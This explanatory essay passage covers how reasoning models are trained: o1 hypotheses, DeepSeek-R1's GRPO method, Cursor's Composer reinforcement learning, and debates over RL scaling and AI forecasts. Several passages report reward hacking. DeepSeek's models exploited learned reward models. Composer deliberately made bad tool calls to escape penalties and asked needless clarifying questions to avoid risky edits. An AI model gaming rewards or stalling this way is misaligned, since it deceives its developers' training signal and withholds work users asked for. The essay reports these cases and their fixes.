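A more ambitious possibility was search in the style of AlphaZero. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program follows a promising path through a tree of partial solutions, adds a few possible next steps, completes the solution from one of them and records whether it succeeded. To decide where to look next, it gives each branch a score:

w/N + α·√(ln N_parent / N)

Here w is the number of successes on the branch, N is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the step before it, and α controls how much the program explores. With α at 1 and 12 visits to the step before, a branch with six successes in ten visits scores about 1.10, and one with a single success in two visits scores about 1.61. The program tries the second branch next because it has visited that branch fewer times. Training on the results improves the model, which improves the next search.

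AlphaZero was strong evidence that this can work, and DeepMind's AlphaProof had used a related method to find formal mathematical proofs. The method was also a natural way to put more compute into training. But it is complicated, and keeping many unfinished solutions open takes a lot of computing resources. OpenAI's comments and the rumours also suggested that o1 didn't use it.

The last explanation was learning to correct. A developer takes a failed chain of thought, searches for a correction that leads to the right answer, and trains the model on the whole sequence, including the mistake. In a related method called stream of search, the developer trains the model on a tree search written out as one long text, including the dead ends. This would explain both the backtracking and the single stream of text, and Rush said many of the experts consulted believed something like it was behind o1.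 But the training process is complex, and there was little published evidence for it. A model may learn to ignore the bad first attempt and write a good second one. The mistakes in the examples may also differ from those the model makes on its own.

All four methods need a verifier during training, so scaling them depends less on the supply of text than on the supply of hard problems with checkable answers. At the end of the talk, Rush said he was interested in moving from prompts to formal specifications. If researchers could build good verifiers for hard problems, language models could work directly towards satisfying those verifiers.

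Nathan Lambert responded to the talk in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (Interconnects, December 2024). He had earlier thought that o1 used process rewards and some search at test time. He now argued that OpenAI could have built it without either, using large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes and some help from other models in continuing failed attempts. He pointed out that even OpenAI's graph of test-time compute did not require search, because OpenAI could have sampled many answers, grouped them by length and plotted each group's accuracy. His own team had seen a model start writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" after an unusually long run of this kind of reinforcement learning.

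### What DeepSeek-R1 disclosed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to o1 and explained how it trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and R1 added several more training stages.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

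A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four are correct. The correct ones get +1.73 each and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens in about 19% of groups for a problem the model solves 10% of the time, and in about 98% for one it solves 0.1% of the time. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems occasionally.

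Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote. The 77.9% comes from a later revision of the paper. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reported the original figure of 71.0%. Each step used 32 questions and the run went through the data 1.6 times, so there were roughly 208,000 different questions. That fits Rush's reading of "data-efficient" as a limited set of problems. The base model, by comparison, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

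R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. When the team doubled the maximum length late in training, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

Of Rush's four explanations, guess and check is the closest to this method. The important difference is that R1-Zero also learned from its failures. Rush had mainly doubted whether such a simple method could teach a model to correct itself, and R1-Zero showed that it could. The more complicated explanations were therefore unnecessary, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o1 the same way.

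DeepSeek had also tried two of those, process rewards and tree search. Process rewards failed because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step was right. The model also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model took extra compute. Tree search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than chess. When the team limited how far each branch could grow, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also struggled to train a model that could judge partial answers well enough to guide the search.

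The paper cautions that these failures do not rule out either approach, and researchers have continued to work on tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses it during reinforcement learning, with branches of 256 tokens and a maximum depth of about 64. Longer branches made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

### Dependence on the pretrained model

DeepSeek's results also suggest that reinforcement learning adds to pretraining rather than replacing it. The team's first experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on AIME. These small models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. Substantial gains appeared only in models with 32 billion parameters or more.

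What a model learned in pretraining seems to matter as well as its size. Mercer and colleagues describe an early replication by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who started from a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% after training on only 8,000 problems.

DeepSeek admits that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero's base model may have already picked up its reasoning habits from the web. To check, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released before o1. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. The gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's, but it could not have come from copying o1.

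Smaller models gained more from imitating R1 than from reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on reasoning generated by R1. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. On this view, the limits on pretraining still matter, even if they no longer determine how capable a model can become.

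The method was also harder to apply outside mathematics and programming puzzles. For writing, DeepSeek had no reliable verifier, and too much training against a learned one led the model to exploit it. The team did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long to run. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. Cursor later worked on this kind of task.

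### The 2025 workshop

From 31 March to 4 April 2025, Rush chaired a workshop in California on what should come after the standard language model. According to IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers* (2025), scaling transformers on "vast amounts of static data" had been so successful that researchers had to ask what was next. The organizers invited work on data efficiency, new training methods and new architectures.

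Several talks were about test-time compute. Aviral Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University, whom Rush had thanked in the o1 slides, spoke on how to optimize it and what was still missing. Azalia Mirhoseini of Stanford and Google DeepMind called it "A New Frontier for AI Capability". Other speakers covered diffusion models for text and alternatives to the usual transformer, and Yoon Kim of MIT asked what transformers would look like in 2027, the year Rush's bet will be settled. The programme suggests Rush saw test-time compute as one of several promising directions.

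### Test-time compute and how to measure it

DeepSeek's tests show how much a model gains from being trained to use its thinking time. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It used fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but barely improved the result. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model working through a long chain of thought can return to an earlier mistake and fix it.

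R1 still benefited from several attempts. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 86.7% with a majority vote, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems. A perfect verifier would therefore have gained about three points over voting. If R1 had had a 79.8% chance of solving each problem, 64 attempts would almost certainly have solved them all, rather than leaving a tenth unsolved. But it solved some problems nearly every time and others rarely or never, so the average overstates how much repeated attempts help with the hardest ones.

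The same model can thus score 80%, 87% or 90% depending on how many attempts it gets and how the answer is chosen. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Noam Brown argues more broadly that performance depends more and more on test-time compute as models become more capable, and that a single benchmark score hides this. Rush had cited Brown's poker research as evidence for the value of search. Longer chains of thought, software built around a model and groups of models working together can all raise performance further.

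Brown proposes that developers report a curve of performance against compute, which would help forecasters separate progress in the models from higher spending on each answer. Brown also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks, the policies they use to decide how to handle dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic high-compute use. Otherwise a company might test a model on a small budget and miss what someone with a much larger budget could get it to do.

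## Reinforcement learning at Cursor and its bearing on forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Rush joined Cursor around January 2025 and worked on reinforcement learning for software engineering, an area DeepSeek had done little work on. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, a model that searches a project, edits files and runs commands until it finishes a task. In October 2025 the company released Composer, its first agent model.

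### How Cursor trained Composer

Rush gave a talk on the training method, and his colleague Lee Robinson gave another version of the talk, *Building Cursor Composer* (2025). Each training task pairs a request like those Cursor's users make with a copy of a codebase in its own virtual machine. The model has the same tools as in the real product and attempts the task many times from the same starting point. In one attempt it might edit a file straight away, while in another it might search the codebase first. A scoring system compares the results, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

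R1-Zero learned in much the same way, but Composer's attempts are far longer. ZenML's *Building Cursor Composer* (2025), a summary of Rush's talk, reports that a single attempt uses 100,000 to a million tokens and includes hundreds of tool calls. The model can install software or run slow commands, so some attempts take much longer than others, and Cursor had to move work between machines to keep them busy. According to Cursor's release announcement, *Composer*, training required hundreds of thousands of virtual environments running at once.

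Robinson says that the model made too many edits at first, some of them unnecessary, and later learned to search and read more before changing anything. Cursor also rewarded the model for using tools efficiently and in parallel, which made the product feel faster.

In the announcement, Cursor claimed frontier-level coding results at four times the generation speed of similar models. It measured the speed itself and based the quality claim on CursorBench, an internal benchmark built from its own engineers' requests. Cursor added in a footnote that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of the time, both did better.

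Rush answered questions about the release in *Composer*, a Hacker News thread that leerob started in 2025. Several readers complained that Cursor had grouped rival models instead of giving each one's score, and had published no standard benchmark results. One pointed out that a graph of training progress had no numbers on its time axis. Rush replied that training was harder to report on, but "roughly our finding here is that RL scales". This is his most direct public statement about scaling from the Cursor period.

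According to ZenML's summary, Composer started at about the level of the best open models, and its benchmark score rose at a regular rate with the logarithm of compute. If the first tenfold increase in compute adds five points, for example, the next five points take another tenfold increase. Rush's remark therefore fits gains that were predictable but required more and more compute. One reader estimated from the graph that about 50% more compute would have let Composer match the best models, and asked why Cursor had stopped. Rush said only that the team thought the model was already quite useful.

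Rush was less forthcoming about Composer's base model. Asked whether Composer was a fine-tuned open model, he replied that the main focus was reinforcement learning after pretraining, "the best way to get the model to be a strong interactive agent". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Composer*, called these answers evasive. Without knowing the base model, outsiders couldn't tell how much of Composer's ability came from Cursor's training.

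### Composer 2

Cursor disclosed more about its next model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) lists Rush among its contributors, along with Niklas Muennighoff, the first author of the repeated-data paper. The team started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture of experts from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued pretraining it on a large dataset, mostly code, and then began reinforcement learning.

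The team never used the same task twice during reinforcement learning, so it constantly needed new ones. By contrast, the 2023 paper had found that pretraining text can be reused for about four passes. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) described one way to make new tasks by deleting a feature from a working program, so that some of its tests fail, and asking the model to rebuild it. The tests then serve as the verifier.

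Cursor also removed the division by the group's standard deviation from DeepSeek's formula for comparing attempts. Suppose 16 attempts are all correct, but one loses 0.01 points for style. DeepSeek's formula gives that attempt a score of −3.87, which is larger in magnitude than the score a correct solution gets when only four of the 16 succeed. Without the division, the score is about −0.01.

Another part of the reward controls test-time compute. The training program subtracts a penalty for effort:

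C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k at 1 and q at 0.5, going from 0 to 3 units of effort raises the penalty by the same amount as going from 8 to 15. The penalty therefore strongly favors quick work on easy tasks but still lets the model keep working on hard ones.

The table gives scores in percent, all from runs in Cursor's own software. Only the first column of scores is from an internal benchmark.

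| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 (base model) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 beat its base model by 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The gains on the last two, which are public benchmarks, look smaller against the scores Kimi's developers reported for their own model, which were 50.8 on Terminal-Bench and 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On that comparison, Composer 2 was less than a point better on SWE-bench Multilingual.

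The largest gain came on the test most like Cursor's own training tasks. Cursor argues that public benchmarks are a worse guide than its internal CursorBench, because they focus on small bug fixes and some of their answers have leaked into training data. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common versions of SWE-bench. Cursor's criticism is fair, but nobody outside the company can check its CursorBench scores. The results are good evidence that this training can specialize a model, but weaker evidence that it improves coding ability in general.

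### Learning from live users

Cursor also trains on real use because a virtual machine can reproduce a programmer's computer but not the programmer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The system collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current model, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model's parameters. Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours.

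In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The improvements in quality are small, but the method gets a training signal from work that has no tests.

User feedback is also an imperfect verifier. At first Cursor threw out any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make incorrect calls when it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson's team fixed both problems by changing the rewards.

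### Composer 2.5 and the case for a larger base model

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model used the same Kimi base and training recipe as Composer 2 and ranked third on a coding-agent index run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. That ranking is better evidence of quality than a CursorBench score because CursorBench is Cursor's own benchmark.

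Robinson credits the improvement to more training environments, harder problems and new learning methods. One of these methods, textual feedback, helps when the model would otherwise have to learn from a single reward after hundreds of thousands of tokens. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training program goes back to that point and adds a reminder of the available tools. The reminder makes some choices more likely, and the program then trains the model to make those choices more often without it.

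Composer 2.5 supports the view that post-training now accounts for much of the progress, since Cursor kept improving its product without a new base model. But Cursor has also found evidence that pretraining still matters. Its researchers continued pretraining a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version a short round of supervised training and an identical run of reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. The experiment covers only three versions of one model and measures reward after a fixed number of steps, so it shows that better pretraining leads to higher reward at that point, but not whether it raises the maximum reward that longer training could reach.

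Cursor's plans suggest the same. Robinson said in mid-2026 that Cursor wanted a much bigger model and ideally its own full pretraining run, with more data, more compute and more reinforcement learning. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, had completed its purchase of Cursor. The purchase gave Cursor access to far more chips for this training.

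This change of strategy doesn't prove that reinforcement learning had reached a limit. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes the original choice of an open base as a way to get a useful model to customers quickly, and Robinson said that Cursor also wanted more control over training and a model that was good at more than code. Post-training and pretraining seem to complement each other here, because Cursor's large gains from post-training built on a trillion-parameter model whose pretraining another company had paid for.

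Rush left Cursor on 24 August 2026, ten days after the announcement, and does not appear to have made a public statement about scaling since. His last substantial interview while at Cursor was The Information Bottleneck's *The Future of Coding Agents with Sasha Rush* (April 2026). According to the hosts' description, part of the conversation was about how much of today's progress comes from better ways of using models as well as from better models.

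### The dispute over scaling reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a scaling formula for reinforcement learning in 2025:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R_0 is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R(C) approaches, B sets how steeply the curve climbs, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. With B at 1, the model has made 9% of that gain at a tenth of C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 8% of the total gain.

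The formula can both describe and predict results. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, performance closely followed a curve that the team had fitted to the early part of training. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* notes that the researchers used about a quarter of the compute to predict the outcome of the rest.

This result complicates Rush's remark that "RL scales". Near its midpoint, the curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale, so Composer's regular gains are consistent both with improvement that could continue for a long time and with improvement that will level off after another tenfold increase in compute. A ceiling applies only to a particular combination of base model, tasks and method. A developer who reaches it can change one of these and start a new curve, which is another reason for Cursor to want a larger base model.

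The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic, and argues that reinforcement learning for language models "scales surprisingly poorly". He starts from OpenAI's graphs for o1, in which a hundredfold increase in test-time compute corresponds to a rise from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark. On his reading, the same rise from more reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times the training compute. He also thinks most of the benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought, which the developer or user has to pay for with every answer. Developers could afford huge increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their training budgets, but they can't repeat them once it costs as much as pretraining.

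Ord's point about cost is strong, and Cursor's logarithmic gains are consistent with it. His conclusion about the future is less secure because the slope comes largely from early reasoning models, and developers have since changed their methods. They can also train other models on long chains of thought, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on R1's. A developer then pays for the expensive reasoning once and can reuse the results.

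Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Khatri and colleagues say it does, and give tool use as an example. Cursor's report cites several papers for the opposing view, that it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. One way to test this is to give the model K attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the average score should rise while this best-of-K score barely changes.

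During Composer 2's training, both scores rose on held-out tasks as well as CursorBench. Cursor concluded that training was expanding the range of problems the model could solve. The result is a useful reply to the sceptics, but it doesn't settle the matter, because best-of-16 can also rise on problems the base model could already solve. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance becomes 81%, but the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem in 10,000 attempts.

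Raising a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in ten is a large practical advance, whether or not it counts as a new ability. The difference between improving an ability and gaining a new one matters more in the long run, because a model that never solves a problem can't learn to solve it without easier practice problems, hints or better pretraining.

### What this means for forecasts

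Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 differ little in pretraining compute but are 25 points apart on Cursor's benchmark. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining compute would miss that gap, the effect of letting a model think for longer, and any discovery that gets more out of the same compute.

That last effect appears to be large. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. A model trained with 10^26 operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, would need about 18 trillion tokens at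 Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters. That is a small part of the 300 trillion that Epoch AI estimates are available. Developers often train on more data than this ratio suggests, but forecasts that assume much larger training runs may still predict a data shortage too early.

An outside estimate, from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If compute also grows fourfold a year, the rate Kim's team used for pretraining, the combined gain is 24-fold a year. Over three years, compute alone would grow 64-fold, and the combined gain would be almost 14,000-fold. This assumes that both trends continue and that their effects multiply, and neither is certain. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important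 resource" for AI research.

People who know all this still forecast very different dates. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

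Neither forecast comes from Rush, and the two don't predict exactly the same event. Patel's argument depends on whether the methods that work in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and reward the model at once, will also work in AI research. In parts of AI research, an agent can check its results quickly, for example when it tries to speed up a piece of code or lower the loss of a small model. Robinson says that Cursor's researchers already use agents to launch and monitor training experiments. Other questions, such as whether a new design will still work at a hundred times the scale, take a large training run to answer, and a developer can afford only a few of those.
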